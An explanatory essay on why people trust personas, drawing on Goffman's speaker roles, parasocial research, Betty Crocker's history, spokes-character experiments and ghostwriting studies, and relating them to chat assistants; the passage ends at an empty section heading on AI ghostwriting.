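# What trust in human spokespeople and scripted personas tells us about trust in AI personas

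## What does it mean to trust a persona?

A persona is a consistent public character, with a name and a manner, through which words reach an audience. Companies, politicians and broadcasters have long addressed the public through personas, and often several people write, voice or approve the words. Marshall and Barbour, who argued for persona studies as an academic field in the first issue of the journal *Persona Studies*, use the term more broadly and value it as a way to describe how the individual relates to society. A persona in the narrower sense need not correspond to any real individual. Chat assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that converse under a name and with a trained character, are a recent kind of persona, and it is an open question whether people trust them for the same reasons they trusted earlier ones.

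Suppose a flour company answers customers' letters under the name of a woman who doesn't exist. The company owns the name, as one American flour company owned the name Betty Crocker, and a different clerk writes each reply. A customer asks why her cakes sink in the middle, and a friendly letter advises less baking powder. Her next cake rises. She keeps writing and getting good advice, and after a few years she would say that she trusts the woman who signs the letters.

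It seems wrong to call her trust a mistake, since the advice was good, but it is harder to say what she trusts. It can't be the signer's honesty, because the signer does not exist. She may be trusting the recipes' track record, the company and its reputation, or simply the warm and steady manner of the letters. Which of these she trusts matters little while she asks about cakes, but it would matter a great deal if she asked about her child's fever.

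### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday idea of a "speaker" into three roles that different people can fill. The animator utters the words. Goffman called it "the talking machine" and thought of it as a position in a communication system more than a social role. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is, in a somewhat legal sense, "committed to what the words say". Goffman called the combination the production format of an utterance. In ordinary conversation we assume that one person fills all three roles, and this assumption is so natural that Goffman admitted he could not stop using "speaker" that way himself.

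In institutions, the person who speaks the words routinely isn't the person who wrote them or the one committed to them. In one of Goffman's examples, the simultaneous translation of a speech, the interpreter speaks the words, the politician is committed to the content, and a speechwriter may well have written the original. The audience has no reason to feel cheated, because everyone knows how such events work.

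For Goffman, the principal is always someone acting in a particular capacity. A committee member can speak as treasurer and a minute later as a private citizen, in the same voice and phrasing, and commit a different party each time. People call this changing hats. It matters particularly for chief executives, who commit the company in a letter to shareholders in a way they do not in a memoir, even if the same ghostwriter (someone who writes words published under another person's name) drafted both.

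Listeners can hold an absent person responsible for words that someone else speaks. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a recorded story in which a woman, Ann, repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann speaks the words, but the story presents Don as accountable for them. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary who reads a speechwriter's text while the head of state bears social responsibility for it. Experiments would be needed to establish whether a large audience really holds the politician responsible rather than the familiar spokesperson.

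To describe brand characters, we need one more idea, the figure, which is a character who exists only inside the talk. When someone tells a story and does the voices, the people in the story are figures. Goffman noticed that parents speak for dolls, teddy bears and toy robots, so small children learn very early to speak for beings other than themselves. A cartoon mascot is much the same kind of figure. Oddly, the company puts the mascot's name where readers expect a principal's.

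Goffman was writing about talk, but his scheme extends easily to a printed letter if the animator is whoever or whatever delivers the words. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a much broader extension, the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's suggestion that the scheme could cover all human action. The table applies the scheme to six familiar kinds of persona and describes the typical arrangement for each, though individual cases vary.

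| Persona | Animator | Author | Principal | Where it departs from ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News anchor | The anchor | Writers and producers, often with the anchor | The news organisation, and in part the anchor | Author and principal are shared |
| Ghostwritten chief executive | The executive, or the printed page | A ghostwriter | The executive, often on the company's behalf | The author is hidden |
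| Press secretary | The secretary | Speechwriters and other staff, sometimes the secretary | The head of state or government | The principal is absent, but openly named |
| Brand character | An actor, a drawing or a signature | Copywriters and clerks | The company | The named character fills no role; the author is hidden |
| VTuber (a streamer who appears as an animated character) | A performer, usually unnamed | Mostly the performer, who improvises | The performer, the agency, or both | The animator is hidden; the principal is often unclear |
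| Chat assistant | Software that displays or voices the text | A language model; no person chose the sentences | The developer, a business using the model, or nobody | No human author of the sentence; the principal is unsettled |

The chief executive and the press secretary have nearly the same arrangement, in which one person talks and another writes, but the press secretary's audience knows about it. A listener who dislikes the press secretary's message can therefore blame the president. The executive's readers may take the prose as evidence of what the executive thinks, which it may not be. The VTuber's face is hidden behind a cartoon fox, but the performer is there in real time and makes up most of the words. The live stream therefore contains more "fresh talk", Goffman's term for speech composed on the spot, than many signed editorials do.

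The chat assistant fits the scheme worst. It runs on a language model, a program that continues a given text using patterns learned from a vast body of human writing. At each turn, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the model receives the whole conversation so far, laid out like a theatre script with tags showing who is speaking, and continues the script. The company that trained the model shaped the character and its manner, and the user's questions steer the conversation, but no person chose the words of a given reply and meant them.

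*Chatting with Bots* (2024) collects reasons to think that a chatbot's output can be an assertion. If it could not, there would be no position for a principal to hold. People use chatbots as they do because the output is informative often enough to be useful, and the common complaint that a model "hallucinates" makes sense only if the output presented something as fact. Chatbots also behave in conversation much like people who make assertions, although the paper does not infer from this alone that they are linguistic agents. If these reasons are good, an assistant's answer can be an assertion while it remains an open question whose position it states. That question had an answer for the flour company's letters, even if few correspondents thought to ask it.

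The accountable party is the person or organisation that an aggrieved reader can blame, sue or force to issue a correction. This is usually the principal. But a VTuber's performer may be fully committed to an opinion even though viewers can't find them, so viewers have to complain to the agency instead.

### A bond with someone who cannot reply

The standard account of why people warm to a persona dates from 1956, when Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published a paper on mass communication in the journal *Psychiatry*. According to Hippel's *Parasoziale Interaktion* (2003), they thought that radio, film and above all television could create an illusion of meeting the performer face to face. Television shows what people normally notice in company, such as looks and behaviour, and the performer talks directly to the viewer.

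A performer guesses how the audience will react and adjusts to the guess, perhaps by pausing for a laugh or answering an objection nobody has voiced. The better the performer seems to adjust, the more the audience tends to react as expected. Horton and Wohl called this "simulacrum of conversational give and take" para-social interaction. It is an illusion because, as Schramm notes in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, the persona's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions do not reach the persona. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, or switch off, but they cannot change the terms of those relationships. Performers get no feedback, so they rely on assumptions about the audience.

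Horton and Wohl thought this was deliberate. In a passage that Reagle quotes for students in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*, they wrote that the personas of "personality" programmes take great pains to create an illusion of intimacy. They did not treat viewers who feel this intimacy as lonely or deluded. Hippel complains that later researchers often treated parasocial bonds as substitutes for friends, whereas in Horton and Wohl's account they usually supplement ordinary relationships and replace them only in extreme cases.

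Researchers now distinguish parasocial interaction, the sense of give and take during a broadcast or similar encounter, from a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that lasts between encounters. The woman who writes to the flour company seems to have a parasocial relationship. Unlike Horton and Wohl's viewers, she gets replies, though never from the person she imagines.

A parasocial bond is probably not a form of trust by itself. Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, treats it as an open question how parasocial relationships operate alongside feelings of trust in politics and marketing. She also notes that people form combative parasocial relationships with figures they dislike. It would be strange to say that a viewer who argues every night with a pundit he hates therefore trusts him. A bond might lead to trust, make a person more willing to listen and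 so give trust a chance to form, or do neither.

The way studies measure parasocial bonds makes their link to trust harder to interpret. One widely used questionnaire asked people whether they would like to meet their favourite newscaster in person, and Hippel objects that wanting ordinary social contact is a poor sign of a parasocial bond. Several contributors to Forster's handbook found a similar problem in their own areas, where theories about parasocial experience were tested with measures of liking or perceived similarity. So a study that links stronger parasocial bonds to more trust in a persona may show only that people trust those they like.

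### Credibility, reliance and calibration

Persuasion researchers use a separate term, source credibility, for how expert and how honest an audience judges a source to be. These two judgments can differ. A car buyer may believe that a used-car dealer knows a lot about gearboxes but doubt that he will be honest about the one in the car he is selling. The same buyer may trust a friend to be honest but know that the friend doesn't understand gearboxes.

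With a persona, the two judgments may also be about different parties. Expertise belongs mainly to the author, who knew what to write. It is harder to say whose honesty is being judged. A press secretary can be scrupulous and still pass on a falsehood supplied by a superior, so a listener who correctly judges the secretary to be sincere has not learned whether the superior is honest. In the case of the flour company, it makes sense to ask whether the company is honest, but not whether the signer is.

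Credibility is the audience's judgment of a source, so it can be high even when the source's advice is bad. To tell whether trust is warranted, we need to separate what people say about a source, what they do with its advice, and how good the advice is. Stated trust is the answer someone gives on a survey, while reliance is acting on what the source says. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the source is on the matter at hand.

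How often people follow advice can differ from how often it is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on cooking and 60% of the time on medicine, and the audience follows the advice 90% of the time on both subjects. Assume people cannot tell the adviser's good answers from the bad ones, so they follow good and bad answers at the same rate.

| Per 100 questions | Cooking | Medicine |
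|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 90 | 60 |
| Answers followed | 90 | 90 |
| Right and followed | 81 | 54 |
| Wrong and followed | 9 | 36 |
| Right but ignored | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong and ignored | 1 | 4 |

The audience follows 90% of the adviser's answers, whatever the topic. The adviser is right about cooking 90% of the time, so reliance matches reliability there, but only by coincidence. A researcher who tested only recipes would wrongly conclude that the audience's trust was well calibrated. On medicine, the adviser is right only 60% of the time, so reliance exceeds reliability by 30 percentage points. The audience therefore acts on four times as many wrong answers about medicine as about cooking, where mistakes do less harm.

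Averages can hide the problem. If the audience followed 75% of the advice on both subjects, and asked about both equally often, its reliance would equal the adviser's overall accuracy. But it would still rely on the adviser 15 percentage points too little on cooking and 15 points too much on medicine. To measure calibration, researchers have to vary how reliable the source is and check whether reliance changes with it. Asking people how much they trust the source is not a reliable substitute, because they might report much less trust in the adviser's medical answers and still follow 90% of them.

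Matching the rates is also a fairly weak achievement, because an audience can do it and still be unsafe. If the audience cuts its medical reliance to 60% by choosing at random which answers to follow, it is calibrated but still acts on 24 wrong answers in every 100 questions. An audience that could recognise the 40 wrong answers would also follow 60%, but all of those would be correct.

How much someone should rely on an adviser also depends on the alternatives. If someone's own guesses about medical questions are right half the time and there is nobody else to ask, it is sensible to follow every answer from an adviser who is right 60% of the time. But if a pharmacist down the road is right 85% of the time, always following the adviser instead means getting 25 more answers wrong per 100 questions. So heavy reliance on a mediocre source does not prove that people are gullible, because they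 may not have had a better one.

### When human evidence carries over

Most of the evidence on personas concerns anchors, spokespeople, mascots and celebrities. Chat assistants also have names and manners, but the evidence carries over to them only where the same mechanism produces the trust.

If the woman with the sinking cakes trusted the letters because her cakes then rose, a chat assistant whose recipes work could earn trust in the same way, and we can learn something about its users from her. If she trusted them because she assumed the company would not let a bad answer go out under its name, the evidence applies only to users who believe that somebody takes responsibility for an assistant's answers in the same way, and some users may never have thought about it. The comparison is harder if she trusted the letters because they were warm. An assistant can be warm too, but it also replies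 to what the user has just typed, which a broadcast persona could not do, and researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" still fits.

Similar trust scores don't show which of these explains the trust, because two people can both give a source six out of seven for unrelated reasons. Changing the suspected cause and measuring whether trust changes is more informative. Suppose people trust a human spokesperson less after learning that nobody will answer for the spokesperson's words, but learning the same about an assistant's words doesn't reduce their trust in it. Then trust in the spokesperson depended on accountability and trust in the assistant depended on something else, even if the two scores were close at the start.

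## How did the public treat Betty Crocker and other names shared by many writers?

By 1945, General Mills, the world's biggest flour miller, had spent about $10 million building up its character Betty Crocker. *General Mills of Minneapolis* (1945), a profile in the business magazine Fortune, explained how the company managed her at the height of her fame. Later writers have often retold the story, sometimes inaccurately.

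The name Betty Crocker dates from 1921, when Washburn Crosby, the main firm that later merged into General Mills, ran a contest to sell its Gold Medal flour. An executive thought women would find it odd if a man answered letters about recipes. The company took the surname of another executive, added "Betty" because it sounded cosy, modelled the signature on one woman employee's handwriting and taught other employees to forge it. Fortune describes a recipe contest, but Susan Marks, Betty Crocker's biographer, said in CBS News' *Betty Crocker Unveiled* that it was a picture puzzle with a pincushion as the prize. She said a couple of hundred letters asking for baking advice arrived along with 30,000 puzzles. If Marks is right, people were asking the company for advice before it invented Betty Crocker.

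By 1945 several departments shared the work of being Betty Crocker. Marjorie Child Husted, the director of home service, devised recipes and advice with forty assistants, and advertising copywriters wrote what Betty said in print. Betty Lutz Bucholz, who worked in Chicago, was her voice on the radio. About 4,000 letters arrived each working day. The mail room answered some 80% of them with form letters and sent the rest to Husted's department for individual attention. That left about 800 letters a day, equivalent to twenty for each of Husted's assistants.

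In Goffman's terms, Betty Crocker had dozens of animators and authors, and the principal was General Mills. There were even more animators in the 1920s, when a different woman played Betty in each city, all reading scripts from Minneapolis, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Betty Crocker*. The company was vague about whether Betty was a real woman but open about its own part. A radio announcer introduced "your Betty Crocker, brought to you by General Mills".

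### The rules for writing as Betty

The advertising and legal departments drew up a "Betty Crocker policy" to guide the copywriters, similar to the character documents AI companies now publish for their models. Fortune gave a reason for only one or two of the rules, so we have to infer the reasons for the rest.

Betty Crocker's style could change with the audience, but she always had to sound like a dignified gentlewoman. This did not make the recipes more accurate, but it let dozens of people write as her without readers noticing when the writer changed.

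She also had to be friendly but not intimate, because an intimate correspondent remembers your last letter, and mail room staff sending out 3,200 form letters a day can't. Many readers were intimate with her anyway. They began "dear friend" and wrote about their marriages, children and feelings of inadequacy, according to Literary Hub's *How a Single Cookbook Shaped What It Meant to Be an American*.

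The rule that Betty must stick to home economics mattered most for reliability, because the staff could test a recipe. Atlas Obscura's *The Unsung Women of the Betty Crocker Test Kitchens* describes how staff repeatedly adjusted the measurements and baking times, hired home cooks around Minneapolis to try the recipe and take notes, and then revised it using the notes. They had no such procedure for advice about a husband or a child's fever. As long as Betty never answered such questions, readers had no occasion to rely on her for medical advice because they trusted her recipes. In practice the rule was applied loosely, since Husted also had "Betty" interview Hollywood stars about their home lives.

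An episode from the 1970s suggests how much Betty Crocker's reputation depended on product testing. Barbara Jo Davis, who had joined the Betty Crocker kitchens in 1968, recalled that executives pushed a ring cake mix onto the market without the usual tests. The cake came out perfectly for anyone who followed the directions exactly, but most customers couldn't reproduce it, and some complained by mailing their failed cakes to the company. Davis and her colleagues had opposed the release, so she was not a neutral witness.

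Betty was never to discuss her private life. With so many people writing as her, the details could have conflicted. One writer might have given her a sister and another made her an only child. Nearly anything the company published about her past would also have been false.

Betty was to write "we" rather than "I" whenever possible. The magazine reported that it would be unsound, and perhaps illegal, to present her as a superwoman who devised every recipe and answered every letter herself. A careful reader could infer from "we" that Betty had a staff, but not that Betty herself didn't exist.

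The last and most lawyerly rule was that anything Betty said had to be "literally true with respect to some current member" of the home economics staff. This was stricter than it sounds in one way, because the company had to stop using a claim once the only person it was true of had left. But it was also quite lax, because different claims could be true of different people. For example, if one home economist had baked with sour milk for twenty years and another had never had a pie crust fail, a letter could make both claims even if nobody on the staff fit both.

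A statement can also pass this test and still mislead. Marks found an instruction from the early 1920s for staff to answer requests for a photograph by writing that Betty did not like having her picture taken. Even if someone in the department did dislike cameras, people who got that reply would have believed that Betty was a real, shy woman in Minneapolis.

The company's lawyers worked on Betty Crocker's name as well as the words attributed to her. They believed the trademark was strong enough to stop even a real woman named Betty Crocker from using the name commercially.

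### What the company's survey measured

Fortune reported a company survey in which 91% of American housewives knew of Betty Crocker and 56% correctly linked her to General Mills. If both figures refer to all housewives, at least 35% knew the name but could not say which company was behind it. They would have had trouble saying who was responsible if a recipe went wrong.

The survey did not measure trust. A woman who knew the name and the company would count in both percentages even if she thought the recipes were bad. The figures also don't show how many women followed Betty's advice or believed she was real, since a woman could link Betty to General Mills by assuming she was an employee there.

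Popular histories have recast this fame as popularity or influence. Marks (2007), in *Finding Betty Crocker*, wrote that the magazine named her the second most popular American woman, after Eleanor Roosevelt. The Minnesota Historical Society and CBS News repeat the claim, and Literary Hub calls her the second most influential. The magazine actually described her as "without much doubt" the woman best known to American housewives, except for Mrs Roosevelt. This was an editor's estimate of how many people had heard of her, not a ranking of popularity or influence.

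### Readers who learned the truth

The same article has a reputation as an exposé. Marks told CBS News that it called Betty Crocker a fraud and a fake, but the passage about her uses neither word, and its tone is fond and amused. In *Unmasking Betty Crocker*, an essay for the magazine's own archive newsletter, Raymond (2024) wrote that the piece shocked many who idolised her but did General Mills no harm in the long run. Raymond supports the second point by citing the company's current revenues of over $20 billion, which are weak evidence of how Betty Crocker's correspondents felt in 1945.

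Sales of *Betty Crocker's Picture Cook Book* are closer in time to the article. The book came out in 1950, five years after the article, and sold 18,000 copies a week at first. But the article ran in a business magazine, and nobody knows how many of the cookbook's buyers had seen or heard about it, so we can't tell from these sales how people reacted to the disclosure.

The reactions of people who learned the truth in person are more informative. Atlas Obscura reports that visitors to the company's test kitchens often asked whether Betty was at work that day, and that receptionists kept tissues ready for those who cried when told she wasn't real. Decades later, while promoting her book in 2005, Marks estimated that about half the people she talked to were surprised to hear that Betty Crocker was not real. She thought some felt "a little duped", and one man at a book signing said he felt somewhat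 taken advantage of.

These reactions are evidence of a parasocial bond, but much weaker evidence of trust in the advice. A visitor who wept in the lobby because she could not meet Betty Crocker might still have gone home and baked the same pie. Nobody seems to have checked whether such visitors kept following the advice. Marks's "half" comes from conversations with people who turned up to talk about Betty Crocker, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a survey result.

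The literary scholar Elizabeth Blake notes in Smithsonian magazine's *The Real Betty Crocker May Never Have Existed* that women often saved Betty's replies, and that many of them debated whether she was a real person. Marks's grandmother wrote for help with meal planning in 1950 and doubted that the answer came from Betty herself, but she kept the letter for about half a century. Marks believes that many people who wrote in knew Betty wasn't real and wanted a reply from someone who seemed to know everything. That may be right, but anyone who felt cheated and stopped writing would be missing from the letters.

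General Mills disclosed much of the truth itself. A 1948 advertisement introduced the home economists behind the name and listed their degrees. Blake observes that the notes above the cookbooks' recipes carefully avoided pretending that Betty was real, and often credited the women who had sent the recipes in. A reader who noticed could move her trust from the character to the staff, whose qualifications she could assess. The truth about Betty Crocker therefore did less damage than it might have, because the people behind the name had real expertise.

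### Prudence Penny, Ann Landers and Aunt Sammy

Writers who shared other names divided the work differently. Prudence Penny was the byline of home economics columnists in William Randolph Hearst's newspapers from the 1920s, and at one time about thirty people used it. Each usually wrote for her own paper, and some gave local cooking demonstrations, so a reader could meet the Prudence Penny whose column she read. Mabelle Burbridge, an early holder of the name in New York, promised readers that she used no form letters. She reportedly answered 70,000 letters in her first year. That is about one every two minutes over 300 eight-hour working days, so either the replies were very short or she had help.

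In 1963 a man, Hyman Goldberg, took over the byline at the New York *Daily Mirror* from a woman who had held it for 26 years. His recipes were often extravagant, which did not suit the name. The next year he told the story himself in the *Saturday Evening Post*. A reader who had trusted the column for its thrift would have been wrong to keep trusting it, and she could not have known from the byline that the writer had changed.

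Ann Landers, the advice columnist, was mostly written by one person at a time. Ruth Crowley, a Chicago nurse, created the pen name in 1943 and asked her children to help keep her identity secret. After she died in 1955, several writers filled in for three months until Eppie Lederer won a contest for the job. Lederer wrote openly as Ann Landers for 47 years, until her death in 2002, and did not want anyone to continue the column. During that time the name belonged to an identifiable woman who could answer for what she had written. She retracted a 1996 warning that birds might explode from eating the rice thrown at weddings. But she also gave advice well outside her competence, which a rule like Betty Crocker's might have prevented. In 1965 she told readers that wedding gifts belong to the bride, and law professors have since used that column to teach community property.

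The US Department of Agriculture created Aunt Sammy, a radio character who went on the air in October 1926 with recipes and household advice for farm wives. One woman at the department tested the recipes, another wrote the chatty parts and a third coordinated the menus. Each radio station had its own performer, chosen to suit the local accent, and 194 stations carried the programme by 1932. Aunt Sammy was presented as Uncle Sam's wife, so adult listeners could hardly have missed that the government had invented her.

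Listeners still sent more than 25,000 letters in four months, and by 1928 the department had sent out 205,000 copies of Aunt Sammy's recipe book. Asking for a recipe book is a small commitment, so these numbers don't show that anyone trusted her very far. But they make it unlikely that people needed to believe a persona was a real woman before asking her for advice.

### Experiments on brand characters

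With each of these names, the public met the character, the recipes and the sponsor together, so we can't tell from the history how much the character contributed. Marketing researchers have tried to find out using spokes-characters, their term for invented figures who speak for a brand.

*Spokes-characters* (Garretson and Niedrich, 2004) was the first empirical study of how specific features of these characters relate to attitudes towards a brand. It tested whether features such as apparent expertise or nostalgic appeal make people trust the character, and whether that trust makes them think better of the brand. The results supported this explanation, but mainly for people with little experience of the brand. The character's features had little effect on people who knew the brand well.

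This is what we would expect if customers rely on a likeable character until they have their own experience of the product. Betty Crocker's manner would then have mattered most to a woman writing her first letter, and how her cakes turned out would have mattered more after that. A more mundane possibility is that people who have bought a brand for years hold opinions that no advertisement will change, whether or not those opinions are accurate. The outcome measured was also attitude to the brand, which can be favourable even when the product is poor.

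*Fictional spokes-characters in brand advertisements and communication* (2020), a survey of 260 consumers in Johannesburg, also found that people who trusted a character thought better of its brand. This finding is a correlation, so the respondents may have trusted the characters because they already liked the brands. In two experiments reported in *Should spokes-characters be dynamic* (2021), consumers rated brands with a sincere image more favourably when the character appeared to be moving. The first experiment measured trust in the brand. A drawing that suggests motion is no evidence that a product works, so some of the trust that a character brings is unrelated to reliability.

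A character can also protect a brand after bad news. Folse, Burton and Netemeyer (2013), in *Defending Brands*, ran two experiments that repeatedly measured the same people's attitude to the brand, trust in it and willingness to pay extra for it. The character protected the brand better when the bad news did not concern the trait the character was known for. This suggests that a mascot known for honesty would help more after a faulty batch than after a lie. Responding this way is fairly sensible, provided the mascot's honesty has something to do with the company's.

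The most detailed numbers come from four-year-olds. In the first experiment of *How familiar characters influence children's judgments about information and products* (Danovitch and Mills, 2014), 41 children each picked a favourite from four cartoon characters, including Dora the Explorer and Nemo. They then heard the favourite and a similar-looking stranger disagree about things no child could know, such as the size of an imaginary flower, and said which answer they believed. Next, one of the two characters got three easy facts right and the other got them wrong, for instance claiming that grass is blue. The children then heard three more unknowable questions. Finally, they chose between pictures of clean new objects and pictures of dirty, broken ones with the favourite's image on them.

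| The favourite's answers to the easy questions | Believed the favourite before | Believed the favourite after | Chose the broken object with the favourite's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 70% | 73% | 64% |
| All wrong | 67% | 47% | 69% |

The last two columns leave out two children who could not say which character had answered better. The others noticed the errors. After hearing their favourite character get everything wrong, they believed it about half the time, as they would have by guessing. They did not switch to the stranger who had been right, and the drop from 67% was only borderline statistically significant.

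Children chose the broken comb or torn notebook about as often when their favourite character had been wrong as when it had been right, and the children who believed the character more were no more likely to choose its merchandise. A separate group, shown the objects without character images, chose the broken ones 1.8% of the time. These choices are weak evidence of misplaced trust, since a four-year-old may simply want the picture of Nemo on a broken comb. For the same reason, sales of Nemo combs would be a poor measure of trust in Nemo.

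In a second experiment with 42 other children, the characters gave opinions instead of facts. The children who heard the favourite say odd things, such as that birthday parties are boring, mostly sided with the stranger. But when asked a moment later who had been better at answering, 14 of those 22 children named the favourite.

Children of that age can prefer a stranger to a familiar character when the reason is clear enough. University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes a 2019 study in which 120 preschoolers heard a character such as Mickey Mouse contradict a woman introduced as an expert on fruit. Three-year-olds believed the character, but four- and five-year-olds believed the woman once they were convinced that she knew more. The stranger in the earlier experiments was only another cartoon that had given three right answers, which may not have been enough for children to prefer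 it.

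## Does trust fall when people learn that someone else wrote the words?

Betty Crocker was a fictional character, so other people had to write her letters. A reader has a more straightforward complaint on learning that a publicist wrote a blog signed by a chief executive, who could have written it. Whether the reader minds should depend partly on what they assumed beforehand.

### What readers expect of a signed blog

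Gallicano, Cho and Bivins surveyed 1,518 American blog readers for *What Do Blog Readers Think?*. About a third read company blogs, a third politicians' blogs and a third nonprofits' blogs. The researchers described a fairly respectable kind of ghostwriting, in which the named author supplies the ideas and approves the text but someone else writes it. Readers rated how far they agreed that this was common and that it was okay.

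| Kind of blog | Thought it common | Thought it acceptable | Thought it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 57.2% | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| Politician | 52.1% | 33.9% | 44.5% |
| Nonprofit | 34.2% | 35.5% | 46.6% |

More readers expected ghostwriting on company blogs than approved of it, so at least 17.6% of the readers must have thought it common without thinking it acceptable.

Publicists were far more accepting of the same arrangement. *Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) found that 71.1% of 291 public relations practitioners approved of it. Of those whose organisations had such blogs, 53.7% said that the named author didn't write them. Fewer practitioners (56.3%) approved of answering readers' comments in the executive's name. Only a little over a third of readers accepted each practice.

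To decide whether the practice was honest, Gallicano and colleagues used the "qualified expectation of reality" test, which Wheeler and Gleason devised in 1994 for altered photographs. A fiction passes if the audience will recognise it and so not be deceived, either because it is obvious at a glance or because the setting makes it clear, as when a doctored picture appears in a tabloid. Otherwise the publisher has to disclose it, unless it is too trivial to matter, such as a publicist correcting the commas in an executive's own draft.

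The researchers judged undisclosed ghostwriting acceptable by this test for companies and politicians, because most of their readers expected it, but not for nonprofits. They still advised against it in every case because so many readers disapproved.

Clearing the companies seems generous. The test requires that no reasonable person be fooled, yet about 17% of company-blog readers disagreed that ghostwriting was common, and another 26% were neutral. The question was also about blogs in general, and a reader can believe that most executives use ghostwriters but still assume that the one whose blog they read does not.

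The survey also gives a reason to doubt that readers disapprove only because they are surprised. If that were so, acceptance should fall sharply where fewer readers expect ghostwriting. The share of readers who expected it was 23 percentage points lower for nonprofit blogs than for company blogs, but the share who accepted it was only 4 points lower. Some readers also objected even though the named author had approved every post and could still be held responsible for the words.

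Employees seem to react similarly when their chief executive has someone else write his social media posts. *Employee Perceptions of CEO Ghost Posting* (Hackley, 2020) summarises a study by Kelleher, Men and Thelen in which most employees thought the practice common and accepted it if the executive clearly disclosed it, but those who knew about it rated their boss a less authentic leader. The ghostwriting may not have caused the lower rating, because employees were judging their own bosses, and a boss who delegates his posts may also be remote in other ways.

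A conversational tone, with some humour and some replies, was associated with higher ratings for authentic leadership whether or not the executive had help with the writing. A good ghostwriter can supply that tone, so an executive who writes stiffly might seem more authentic by using one, as long as the staff don't find out.

### Ghostwritten drug trials

A blog's ghostwriter usually works for the person who signs it. In medical research, the ghostwriter may work for the company that makes the drug, while the professor named as author makes the paper look independent. Readers who find this out learn that someone else wrote the paper and that the writer's employer had an interest in its findings.

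Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 50 hospital clinicians a description of a trial of Serovux, an invented antidepressant for children. Some read that the professor in charge took no industry money and wrote the paper with colleagues. Others read that the professor earned about $100,000 a year consulting for the manufacturer and that an uncredited medical writer had written the paper. The methods and results were the same in both versions.

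This design could not separate the effect of the ghostwriting from the effect of the payments. Lacasse, Leo and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 67 nurses, leaving out the payments and changing the patients to adults (*Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility*, 2012). In both studies, participants rated the research on five seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating fell when participants learned of the ghostwriting and payments in the first study, or of the ghostwriting alone in the second.

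| Rating | Ghostwriting and consulting money (2011) | Ghostwriting alone (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Accurate | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| Credible | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| Honest | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| Sincere | 1.52 | 1.63 |

Nurses rated the research as much less honest and sincere when it was ghostwritten alone, but their accuracy ratings fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. When the professor was also taking the manufacturer's money, clinicians lowered their accuracy ratings about as much as their other ratings. Both studies were small and used different participants and patients, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would make sense for people to treat a hidden writer mainly as evidence about honesty, and a paid investigator as a reason to doubt the numbers too.

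The nurses' judgments of the drug changed less than their ratings of the research. Nurses who knew about the ghostwriting estimated that 47.5% of patients benefited, while those who didn't know estimated 53.5%. Neither this difference nor the difference in how many would recommend Serovux to a depressed friend was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real effect, and only 10 of 34 nurses would have recommended the drug even when the authorship was conventional. But many nurses seem to have accepted results they had just rated as less credible.

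In the earlier study, however, clinicians who learned of both the money and the ghostwriter were less likely to recommend the drug, and none of the ten physicians among them recommended it.

Lacasse and colleagues suspected that the nurses reacted as they did partly because ghostwriting violated their expectations. Several participants made comments, in writing or as they handed in their forms, suggesting that clinicians don't generally know ghostwriting happens in medicine. The researchers called this explanation speculative, and they did not ask the nurses what they had known.

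### What a celebrity's apparent authorship is worth

Hiding a ghostwriter is only worthwhile if a message does better when the famous person seems to have written it. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Indonesian Twitter that measured how much better. The researchers ran a vaccination campaign in 2015 and 2016 with 37 celebrities and 9 organisations, who had over 11 million followers in total. The participants let the researchers post from their accounts, drawing on 550 messages that the Ministry of Health had approved. Celebrities could choose formal or casual Indonesian, but they could not edit the messages. They could also veto a message, though none did.

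The celebrities therefore wrote none of the tweets that appeared as their own. In Goffman's terms, they were principals, because they had agreed to stand behind the campaign, but not authors.

The researchers randomly varied whether each message went out as the celebrity's own tweet or as a tweet by an ordinary participant, usually a university student, which the celebrity then retweeted with the participant's name attached. Followers liked or retweeted the celebrity's "own" messages about three times as often, with 123% more likes and 278% more retweets.

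The difference in retweets may partly reflect how Twitter worked. Each message showed only its original writer and the last person to retweet it. A fan who retweeted a celebrity's retweet was therefore sending her followers a message from an unknown student, with no sign of the celebrity's involvement. Likes don't have this problem, so the 123% figure for likes is probably a better guide to how much more people approved of a message they thought the celebrity had written.

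The same feature let the researchers test whether seeing the celebrity's name made a difference. They looked at followers of the celebrity's followers, who saw a message when someone they followed retweeted it. These people saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity seemed to have written the message, but only the student's name if the celebrity had retweeted it. They reacted 72% more often when the celebrity's name was shown. In a smaller test, the researchers also randomised which messages reached these people, and got a similar estimate that was not statistically significant.

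The paper calculates from these results that 66% of the celebrity effect comes from authorship. This share is less certain than the comparisons it is based on. The calculation uses the 72% as the value of a celebrity only passing a message on, but those readers saw the celebrity as its writer. It also uses the threefold difference among direct followers as the celebrity's entire effect, but the celebrity was visibly involved in both versions.

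Likes and retweets are also poor measures of whether people think a message is reliable. When the researchers added a public health source to a message, retweets fell by 27%. They suggest that people share things partly to show their own good judgment, and that sharing a message shows less judgment when its quality is already obvious.

The researchers surveyed 2,441 people by phone to look for effects beyond Twitter. Respondents who had by chance been exposed to more of the campaign were more likely to recognise its hashtag and to report recent vaccinations among friends and neighbours. The researchers found no effect on whether respondents had vaccinated their own children, but they could not rule out a substantial one.

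Nobody told the followers who had written the messages. The experiment measured what a celebrity gains by seeming to write a message, and the loss from admitting that someone else wrote it could be larger or smaller.

### When the ghostwriter is an AI

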